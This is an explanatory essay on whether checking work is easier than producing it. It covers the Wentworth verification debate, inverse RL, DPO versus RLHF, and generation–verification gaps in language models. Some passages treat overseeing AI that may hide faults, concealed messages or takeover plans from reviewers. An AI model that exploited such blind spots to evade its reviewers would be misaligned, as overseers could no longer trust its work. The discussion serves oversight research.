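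A value function judges partial work, which agents in the open world must do nearly all the time. An approximate value function is often good enough. Botta and colleagues trained an imperfect process verifier to help a language model write test cases for Python functions. Letting the model erase its last few tokens after a rejection made it more accurate and saved computation. Botta and colleagues expected the verifier's accuracy to depend on how unfamiliar the partial string was.

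### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the general rule that checking an answer is easier than finding one in a LessWrong post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get the rule from studying NP, which by definition contains problems whose answers are easy to check, so they have learned only that the rule holds for problems of that kind.

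His counterexample is about computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is trivial to write one, such as a program that prints "hello". But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that it will halt and stopping if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist.

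Several commenters replied that Wentworth had changed the task. In factoring, someone else chooses the number and the solver has to deal with it. In his example, the generator can choose any program it likes, while the checker has to deal with every program there is. One of them argued that the matching task for a generator would be to produce all the programs that halt. (A computer can in fact list them all if it runs forever, by running every program side by side and printing each one that stops. But the list never reveals that a missing program won't appear later.)

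A halting program has a certificate, the record of its run from start to finish, but there is no limit on how long that record can be. For example, a program can test the odd numbers in turn and stop when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. This program takes only a few lines to write, but nobody knows whether it halts.

In the comments, Wentworth explained that the difficulty comes from having to work "for all" inputs. This matters most when an adversary will look for inputs that the checker gets wrong. The halting example shows that checking can be impossible even when generation is very easy, but it doesn't show that the programs people actually write are hard to check.

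### Sending the work back

Wentworth's main critic in the comments began by pointing out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth later attributed a similar view to Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

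The critic thought the halting example was about borderline cases. Someone asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make a twelve-inch pile. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and careful thought about what "tall" means, but the person who wanted the sand can just ask for a taller pile. In the same way, a customer who receives a program that may or may not halt can send it back.

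This works because a checker is allowed to reject good candidates. A rule that accepts only programs without loops or recursion never accepts one that runs forever, although it also rejects nearly every useful program. Similarly, it is easy to write harmless HTML, the code of web pages, but hard to confirm that somebody else's HTML is harmless, so some websites let users write in a simple formatting language instead. Strict rules also exclude unusual work, including the best of it. Gao made the same complaint about keeping an agent close to familiar plans.

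Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for cases that fool both the checker and the person relying on it. A commenter on his later post argued that code a reviewer is unsure about carries little risk, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation. The danger is code that the reviewer confidently approves by mistake, since a reviewer without doubts has no reason to ask. The commenter expected this to be rare with good reviewers, and thought that a system designed to tolerate errors could survive it.

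Wentworth also argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The critic replied that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. This is a fair comparison of the two jobs because it holds them to the same standard. The critic added that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That is reasonable when a culprit has something to lose and the damage is repairable, but much less reasonable when a single failure would be fatal.

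### Choosing what counts as a proof

Another commenter argued that checking is never harder than finding if one can choose what counts as a proof. Suppose an algorithm A takes any instance of a problem and either finds a proof that the answer is "yes" or reports that there is none. A blank page can then count as the proof, because a checker can run A on the instance and accept if A finds a proof of the original kind. Checking this way takes no more computation than finding the original proof.

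The argument is correct, and it is why P is contained in NP. But it requires an algorithm that is correct on every instance. Being able to write one program that halts doesn't give you such an algorithm, and neither does having a language model that is usually right. An overseer who can't do a task, and doesn't trust the system that can, gains little by running that system again.

More practically, other participants suggested demanding a proof along with the answer. In NP, verifying means checking a certificate, and nobody supplied one in the halting example. A customer can ask for a program together with a proof that it halts, and reject both if the proof is too hard to follow.

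A semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, can be easier to produce than to check. One commenter offered it as a better example of this than halting programs. About one in 2,300 numbers with 1,000 digits is prime, and computers can test whether a number is prime quickly, so it is easy to find two such primes and multiply them. But someone who receives only the product would, as far as anyone knows, have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime.

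This number, like the one in Cook's example, is the product of two primes. Checking it looks easy if the primes come with it, because the recipient can test that they are prime and multiply them. Without them, the recipient has to search for the primes, which looks nearly impossible. The person who made the number had the primes as a certificate from the start, having multiplied them to produce it.

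Knowing the generation method but not the primes doesn't help a checker much. Another participant had pointed out that if the method is trivial, a checker can run it and see whether it produces the proposed answer. This doesn't work when the method makes random choices, because N random bits give 2^N possible runs to try.

Asking a generator to show its working therefore removes the difficulty with semiprimes, but some generators have no working to show. A chess player or a trained policy can pick a strong move without having a proof that it is strong, since a full proof would have to cover every possible reply.

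### Code with a hidden fault

Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. His critic agreed that verifying arbitrary code is much harder, but replied that a correct claim about a particular flaw is usually easy to verify. An attacker can concentrate on hiding a fault in one place, while a defender has to inspect the whole program unless someone points to that place. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that when language models review code, deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it.

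Both claims are true, but they concern different questions. Code is secure if it behaves properly on all inputs, so a single bad input proves it insecure. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years, but running one bad input takes a billionth of a second. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

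A mathematical proof can sometimes show that code has no bugs of a given kind, but it requires an exact statement of what the code is supposed to do. In Wentworth's experience, writing that statement takes at least as much work as writing the code.

One participant in the thread asked what the critic's proposal achieves overall. An AI reports a problem, programmers fix it, and the AI reports another. People ultimately want a good reason to believe that the code does what they intended, and no individual bug report gives them that.

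When reviewers stop reporting faults, that is some evidence that none remain. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a fault, and a reviewer detects a fault 90% of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 9%. If a second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also finds nothing, it falls to about 1%. But if 5% of faults are of a kind that no available reviewer can detect, the chance never falls below about 5%, however many reviewers look. Anyone trying to hide a fault will try to use one that reviewers can't detect.

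The critic then asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases if they existed, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence, arguing that juries are notoriously unreliable, so there must be cases in which one lawyer correctly points out the flaw in another's argument and the jury can't tell. Another commenter doubted this, because jurors may also misunderstand the official criteria or ignore them.

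The critic replied that difficulty comes in degrees. If there are faults that nobody can ever recognise, there should also be some that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and people can look for those. In software, someone who reports a flaw can settle an argument about it by breaking into the system. The critic had looked at some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

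The critic left the discussion at this point, but had the stronger argument on software. Wentworth is right that undetectable examples would go undetected, but this doesn't explain why there are also no known examples that are very difficult to detect. The critic's evidence is thin, though, because it consists of a few contest entries written by people, and a superhuman programmer might do better.

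### A plan whose effects appear late

People can settle an argument about a software vulnerability by trying the attack, which works or fails immediately. Plans often lack such a test. If an AI system designs a hip implant, surgeons can check within weeks whether patients can walk, but checking whether the implant lasts fifteen years takes fifteen years, though hardly any computation. A machine that flexes the joint millions of times gives a faster answer, but it is only a substitute for the real test.

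Other plans are also computationally hard to check. One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* compared the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages to one in co-NP, since someone who knows of a message can reveal it, but there is no easy way to prove from the plan alone that it has none. The commenter said that whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

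Many questions about who can win a game belong to PSPACE. Proving that a player can win means showing that they have a first move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. With ten possible replies at each of ten turns, a complete strategy has to cover 10^10 sequences of replies. If a planner wrote out that strategy as a certificate, no person could read it all.

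Waiting for the result may not help either. Wentworth's 2024 discussion includes the example of a company whose 100 workers each make one part of a product, which fails if any part is bad. When the product fails, the worker who made one of the connectors can't tell whether it was to blame. If each part has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the product works only 37% of the time. A failure raises the chance that any particular part was bad from 1% to just 1.6%, so the company learns almost nothing about the connector.

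This makes checking hard, but not necessarily harder than finding. Someone designing a durable implant has to predict how it will wear, and so does someone checking the design. But as another commenter pointed out, people who generate can stay within what they understand well, while people who verify have to deal with whatever others send them. An implant designer, for example, can stick to alloys and shapes with long track records.

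### Choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth went further in the later discussion and claimed that most real-world problems are outside NP. His example was choosing a refrigerator. He can't write down a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a certain refrigerator is best for him by his long-term values. Even a perfect simulation of him would not be enough, because his stated values and the values his choices reveal both differ from his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

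A commenter replied that this is not a problem in the complexity-theory sense. Counting the solutions to a logical formula is probably outside NP, but the method is easy to describe, since one can try every possibility and count those that work. The only difficulty is how long it takes. Nobody can describe a computation that would produce the answer for the refrigerator, however long it ran. If someone could write a fast scoring function for refrigerators, the problem would be in P, because a computer could score each model in the shop and pick the highest.

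The objection is right, so P ≠ NP doesn't support the claim that judging refrigerators is easy, nor does the halting problem support the claim that it is hard. Choosing a refrigerator is hard because no ground truth is available. Generating candidates takes almost no effort, because the shop's catalogue already lists them. When the options are few and known, nearly all the work of choosing is in evaluating them.

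Wentworth wrote in the post that close research would show most of the goods in his house to be bad in ways that he had not noticed and that make his life worse. Several commenters thought he had answered the wrong question. One pointed out that his argument concerns whether verification is easy, when the claim was that it is easier than generation. A hidden defect in a refrigerator matters to that claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the defect. Others said they could tell that a chair was comfortable, or that a pepper grinder ground pepper, without knowing how to make either. Some also doubted that Christiano believes verification is generally easy. Christiano did not join the discussion.

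Wentworth replied that buyers can easily get the properties they know how to check, but these don't include everything that matters to them. A desk and screen can force someone to hold their neck at an awkward angle, and because people adjust without thinking, they notice only later that their neck hurts. He thought the same would be true of AI systems. If people's survival depends on a system having a property that nobody can verify, checking everything else won't make it safe to hand the work over. He called his view of ordinary goods very testable, but said testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research a great many of them in depth.

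## How much data a reward model and a policy each need

Complexity theory measures how long it takes to check an answer with a known procedure. A learned evaluator has to learn its procedure from examples, which people often have to supply one judgement at a time. Those who expect reward models to need less data than policies usually argue that a reward function is simpler than the policy it implies.

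### Simple rewards and simple policies

Chess fits this argument. Its reward function can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has ever written down a perfect policy, which would have to specify a good move for every position.

A policy can also take less data to learn than a reward model. Imagine a machine with 1,000 screens, each with a green button and a red one. Green always pays more, but the amounts vary from screen to screen without any pattern. The reward function is a table of 2,000 numbers, while the best policy is "press green". Someone learning the payouts has to try both buttons on every screen, but someone learning what to press could reasonably stop after a few dozen screens.

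A learner that only has to press the correct button could use a simpler reward, such as 1 for green and 0 for red. For any task, a reward of 1 for doing what the best policy does and 0 for anything else is hardly more complicated than the policy itself. But this reward contains no information beyond the policy, so if the owner started charging a fee for pressing green, the learner would need the real payouts to work out whether green was still the better choice.

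### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning instead copies the expert's actions directly. The classic argument for learning the reward is that it is simpler than the policy. It may also carry over to new places. A learner who has worked out that a taxi driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything could drive in a town where the driver has never been.

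As in the corridor, though, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that a reward of zero for everything explains any expert's behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Someone who always orders tea may love it, like it slightly more than coffee, or not care at all. Watching a thousand more orders would not distinguish these cases, but seeing what the person orders after the café doubles the price of tea could.

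Ng and Russell found a formula for the rewards that fit. Choose any value V(s) for each state s, and any penalty A(s, a) of zero or more for each action a that the expert avoids. The expert's own actions get no penalty. Then the expert's policy is optimal under the reward

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(next state)] − A(s, a),

where E stands for the expected value. Each of the expert's actions earns exactly enough to make up for the drop in value that follows it, and any other action earns that much or less.

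Finding one reward that fits the expert's behavior is trivial, so Zhao and colleagues aim to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit. Their algorithm learns from a record of past episodes in which each step is labeled with what the expert would do, or only with whether the expert might have taken the recorded action. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the environment, and also depends on how well the record covers the policy used to judge the result. They prove that no method could do much better, and conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is, in a certain sense, "not much harder" than standard reinforcement learning.

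They also prove that if the learned reward never exceeds the true one, and the best policy's value differs by at most ε between the two, then planning perfectly against the learned reward loses at most ε of true value. This partly answers Gao's worry about search, because the planner has no overestimates to exploit. The algorithm avoids overestimates through pessimism, which means lowering reward estimates where the data leave them uncertain.

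The proof covers only environments small enough to list state by state, which excludes conversations and cities. Even an accurate estimate of the set does not show which of its rewards the expert actually cares about, so a robot that has watched the tea drinker would still not know whether to pay double.

### A reward model inside a policy

Comparisons between outcomes remove some of this ambiguity, because people can compare options that no expert would choose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often people prefer A to B determines the difference between the scores of A and B.

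Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses such comparisons to learn a reward in the form of a policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give the formula behind it, which rearranges the exact RLHF solution:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting policy, π is the best policy for the reward r, y is a reply to the prompt x, and β sets the RLHF penalty, as before. The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, DPO adjusts π to minimise

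−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻. With β at 1, the policy then implies an 80% chance that a person prefers y⁺. With β at 0.05, implying the same 80% would take a relative change of about a trillion. That is less extreme than it sounds, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and over 50 tokens the change comes to a factor of about 1.7 each.

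A policy whose probabilities are used to compute a reward in this way is called an implicit reward model. The more usual kind, an explicit reward model, has an extra layer that outputs the score. Engineers can train both kinds from the same language model on the same comparisons with the same loss.

### Why a detour should not help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why training a separate reward model first tends to give better results, even though a policy can learn from comparisons directly.

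This is puzzling because, by the data processing inequality in information theory, processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. The reward model comes from the comparisons and the starting language model, and direct training has access to both. The policy writes new replies in the second stage, but the reward model labels them, so they add no new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues prove this formally. They assume that training finds the exact optimum at every stage, and that the available reward models are exactly the logarithms of the available policies' probabilities. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then the logarithm of the policy that best fits them. If a bonus for varied replies replaces the usual penalty, reinforcement learning makes each reply's probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reply's reward. Since r is the logarithm of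 the reply's probability under the best-fitting policy, e^r is that probability, and the two-stage method ends at the same policy as direct training. With some further assumptions, DPO and RLHF with the usual penalty also end at the same policy.

In their experiments the two methods came apart anyway. The task was to summarise forum posts, using Pythia, a family of small open language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person. To remove other differences, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses the DPO loss throughout. Offline DPO trains on the human comparisons. Online DPO samples 25 summaries of each post, has an explicit reward model rank them, and trains on the highest and lowest. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons. These are the percentages of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the human ones:

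| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from comparisons | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting policy | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Each figure is based on 600 posts, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points, and is averaged over three training runs. The advantage of about six points over a single offline pass is therefore probably real, but the order of the last two rows for the larger model could easily be due to chance.

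### Searching only among the policies of simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's score only from 56.1 to 56.6, which counts against the explanation that extra samples make the optimisation easier. They also built a narrow set of comparisons from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The advantage should have shrunk on this set if it came from explicit reward models making better use of varied data, but online training still raised the score of the offline DPO policy from 56.8 to 65.2.

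Explicit reward models predicted held-out human choices better than implicit ones and were better at picking the best of 25 summaries. But this advantage itself needs explaining, since both kinds had the same starting model and the same data.

The favoured explanation is that for many tasks the reward function is simpler than the best policy. Two-stage training first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. It therefore chooses only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training chooses among all policies.

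Suppose there are a trillion possible policies but only a thousand simple rewards, each with one best policy. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed to pick out a good candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithm of a trillion is four times that of a thousand, so training the policy directly might need about four times as many comparisons as learning the reward first.

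This calculation does not apply directly to two networks of the same size, because they can represent equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on the observation that large neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. They list several possible reasons, including the training algorithm and the architecture, but their argument does not depend on any one of them.

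In best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. A larger reward model brought no clear improvement, whereas a larger policy did. This suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them, but there might also be a limit to what any model could learn from the comparisons used to train the reward model.

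The advantage of online training should disappear on tasks where the best policy is about as simple as the reward. Writing a two-word summary should be such a task, because it requires hardly any planning. Online training raised the score on that task only from 21.9 to 23.2, whereas it had raised the smaller model's score on the ordinary task by nearly ten points.

The other test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model cannot see. A perfect evaluator would need to know every reference summary, and anything that knew them could write a perfect answer by copying. Online training did not help here either, and the score went from 0.354 to 0.352. A second pass of offline training raised it to 0.358, so there was still room for improvement.

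These are good tests because the hypothesis could have failed them. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives. They also expect the two-stage method's advantage to grow on longer tasks, such as those performed by robots or agents that plan many steps ahead, but they did not test this.

### Learning to check without learning to write

An appendix to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains why an implicit reward model might be harder to learn even though policies can be converted into rewards and back. Taking a logarithm turns a policy into a reward, but turning a reward into a policy requires reinforcement learning or something equivalent to work out how each token affects everything that may follow. A policy's next-token scores therefore contain a kind of value function. On this view, a DPO policy has to learn something as complicated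 as a generator even if people only use it to judge responses.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that implicit reward models judge less accurately because they must learn to generate correct answers as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's probability of answering correctly rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β).

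This is because an implicit reward compares the policy with its starting point. Suppose the starting policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 1, training could multiply the probability of each correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, and leave the probabilities of wrong answers almost unchanged. The implicit rewards would then separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the policy would still answer correctly only about once in 45 million attempts.

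They tested this with round trips on a map, the Hamiltonian cycles of the last section. Each prompt described a map that had at least one round trip. The preferred reply listed the towns in an order that formed one, and the rejected reply listed them in an order that did not. After training versions of a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they got these averages over three runs:

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
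|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training maps | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on new maps | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct round trips generated | does not generate | 0 |

The implicit model was a slightly better judge than the explicit one, but it could not produce a single round trip, even for the maps it was trained on.

Razin and colleagues explain the usual weakness of implicit reward models differently. Training changes an explicit model's scores mainly through the language model's internal representation of a reply, so the scores of replies with similar meanings tend to rise together. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, so the model relies more on superficial features of the wording. If it learns to prefer "The bridge is closed", it may not learn to prefer "You can't cross the river there", and may even score that sentence lower than before.

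To check this, they trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with between one and eight billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate on replies like those in training, and on paraphrases and translations. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were outside the training data. A general handicap from having to learn generation would not obviously produce this pattern.

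Their theorem and experiment show that a policy can be a good judge without first becoming a good generator. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, but in the map experiment ordinary training produced one. This weakens the argument in Swamy's appendix to the extent that the argument equates fitting an implicit reward with learning to generate.

It leaves standing Swamy's equivalence theorem and the measured advantage of online training. It also leaves open whether learning a good policy takes more data than learning a good reward. The round-trip model is even a clear case of a policy learning to judge long before it can act. (Starting from the same policy, reinforcement learning against a perfect judge would probably fail too, because the policy would almost never write a correct trip for the judge to reward.)

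Reliance on exact wording could also explain some of Swamy's results. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that relies on them is at no disadvantage there, and under both explanations we would expect online training not to help. The two-word test doesn't clearly distinguish the two explanations either. If Razin's explanation accounts for most of the gap, the lesson is mainly about how to read a score out of a language model, and the gap is weak evidence that judging is generally easier than acting.

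### When each route needs less data

Theoretical comparisons of RLHF and DPO depend heavily on their assumptions. Nika and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features of the prompt and reply. The policy has d_P features of its own, and training finds exact optima. After n comparisons, and leaving out a term that reflects the penalty for departing from the starting policy, the loss in true reward is roughly proportional to

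√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

If the reward and the policy each have 100 features and β is 0.1, then, ignoring other constants, RLHF's error is 0.32 after 1,000 comparisons and DPO's is 1. The errors are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and at 100,000 DPO's is lower, at 0.01 against 0.03. If the policy has 1,000 features and the reward still has 100, DPO does not match RLHF until a million comparisons. So the simpler the reward is relative to the policy, the more data DPO needs before its error is lower than RLHF's.

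In the formula, raising β reduces DPO's error, but a higher β also holds the policy closer to its starting point. With β chosen to balance the two effects, DPO's error scales as √(d_P / n). The two methods then differ mainly in the number of features. Nika and colleagues argue that rewards are most likely to need fewer features than policies in tasks with many connected steps.

The comparison changes if no weighted sum of the reward features matches the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data cannot remove, but DPO can reduce its error by adjusting β as data accumulate, provided that its policies can still represent the right behaviour.

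Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work through these cases for unlimited data and exact training:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse |
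| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two can represent the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

In the second row, collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's own replies does not always let DPO match RLHF. In the last row, it can make DPO outperform RLHF, even when the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more common in practice than the third, because a policy has to represent more than a reward model does.

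They also constructed a task in which RLHF needs less data even though both models can represent everything required and have the same number of parameters. The policy writes two tokens. The reward for the first depends on only k of its d features, and the part of the reward that depends on both tokens is already known. Fitting an explicit reward model therefore only requires finding those k features. In an implicit model, the value of the first token also depends on what the policy is likely to write next, which can make all d features matter. With n training examples, the explicit model's error is at most about √(k log d / n), while the implicit model's is at least about d/n.

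If only ten of 10,000 features matter, then, again ignoring constants, the explicit model's error after 10,000 comparisons is about 0.1 and the implicit model's is at least 1. After about a million comparisons, these bounds no longer show that the explicit model has the lower error. A slower search for the relevant features would keep its error about 100 times lower than the implicit model's, however much data there is.

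This supports the part of Swamy's argument that still holds after Razin's challenge. An implicit reward can need more data because it contains predictions about later tokens, whether or not the policy becomes a good generator. The task is artificial, but Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. When comparisons were scarce, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit one at judging which reply was better and which was safer.

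### Fast and slow learning

For reasoning tasks, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal* (Setlur and colleagues, 2025) among the evidence that learning a verifier helps. A verifier can gain an advantage over imitation if, for example, its error shrinks as 1/n while the imitator's shrinks as 1/√n.

Suppose an answer key marks every solution correctly, and one of a million candidate verifiers always agrees with it. A candidate that is wrong about a share ε of solutions agrees with the key on n random solutions with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). So after 1,000 solutions, one can be 99% sure that every candidate that has agreed with the key on all of them is wrong less than 1.9% of the time. Using four times as many solutions cuts this limit to a quarter, which is below 0.5%.

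Suppose a student imitates an expert who chooses at random between algebra and a diagram for each problem, using each half the time. The student's estimate of how often the expert uses algebra will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 demonstrations, and quadrupling the data to 4,000 demonstrations only halves that error to 0.8 points.

The difference in rates here comes from randomness in the examples, not from whether the model learns to judge or to act. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the student can rule out candidate policies the way one rules out verifiers, and imitation gets the faster rate. A reward model fitted to inconsistent human choices can have the slower rate, as in Nika's bound for RLHF. If algebra and diagrams work equally well, the student performs just as well even if it uses them in the wrong proportions.

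## Whether language models judge better than they generate

A reward model needs special training, but any chatbot can judge whether an answer is right if asked. The same network then produces and checks answers using the same knowledge. The difference between how well it checks answers and how well it produces them is the generation-verification gap. Researchers have reported large gaps, no gap, and gaps where models produce answers better than they check them, partly because they use the same term for different measurements.

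### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the improvement a generator gets when a judge filters its answers. If J(f) is the average quality of the answers from generator f, and f[g] is the same generator after judge g has removed the answers it scores poorly, then

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and the judge accepts a fraction a of its right answers and a fraction b of its wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

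pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

which is higher than p whenever a is greater than b. So a positive gap means only that the judge does better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. A fairly poor judge can manage that.

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from filtering. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the difference between a perfect score and the generator's score.

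Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, instead compare how often a model gives the right answer with how often it correctly accepts or rejects an answer that a user proposes. The judging score has to be corrected for guessing, because random guesses get about half of yes-or-no questions right but very few open-ended ones. If a fraction α of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge that always gives the more common verdict scores α or 1 − α, whichever is larger, so Davidson and colleagues subtract that amount from the judging score.

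Both measures depend on which wrong answers the judge has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is.

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Suppose that both generators are right half the time and that the judge accepts 95% of right answers. Discarding the answers it rejects would then raise the weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 75%, but the stronger model's only from 50% to 53%. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently to the end.

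### Facts, computations and taste

Davidson and colleagues separate three kinds of gap. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list. The computational gap appears in problems like those in NP, where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. The aesthetic gap is the difference between being able to tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant and being able to write it.

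Facts are the easiest of the three to study because they have a ground truth, which taste lacks, and because an experimenter can control which training sentences contain them. Computational problems also have a ground truth, but a model's ability to reason seems to draw on many scattered training examples.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap between judging and generating is especially large in creative work, because a writer has to search for something both good and new while a judge does not. The argument is informal, and the part about novelty is doubtful, because a judge has to know the existing stories to tell whether one is new. Any measurement of an aesthetic gap would also measure agreement with particular readers, so the size of this gap is largely unknown.

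### Teaching models invented facts

To find out how the factual gap arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). One was that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained eight models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained only statements, not the questions used to test whether a model could produce the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") or verify it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?").

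In the first phase, all eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but almost never give the right one itself. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so watching it would not have revealed the gap opening or closing.

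In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. Verification levelled off at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues changed the facts by rewriting every training sentence with a new answer, then continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they often accepted both the new one and the old one. The researchers call this a multi-verse state. It is not very surprising, because no training sentence contained a statement that the old answer was now wrong. News and encyclopedias seldom contain such statements either.

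If the wrong candidate is the old answer, generation does better than verification, because the model produces the right answer but fails to reject the wrong one. Judging was easier in the first two phases, where the wrong pairings that Davidson and colleagues describe use real diseases, such as asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could reject that pairing just because the two names had never appeared together. Wrong pairings that mixed up two of the invented drugs would have been a harder test, and verification's early lead might have been smaller.

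### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies that train frontier models knows how often a model saw a given fact in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore used three sets of public records from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The false candidates were close to the truth, with closing values within 2% of the real ones and game scores off by one to ten points.

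The results followed the same order as the training experiment. With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify a fact. With more coverage they could verify it but not reliably produce it, and with plenty they could do both. Models reached this last stage for share prices from earlier years than for game scores, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

These averages cover the three sets of records, with the models on their low reasoning setting. For the last column, I calculated how well each model would judge if it recognised exactly the facts it could produce and guessed the rest.

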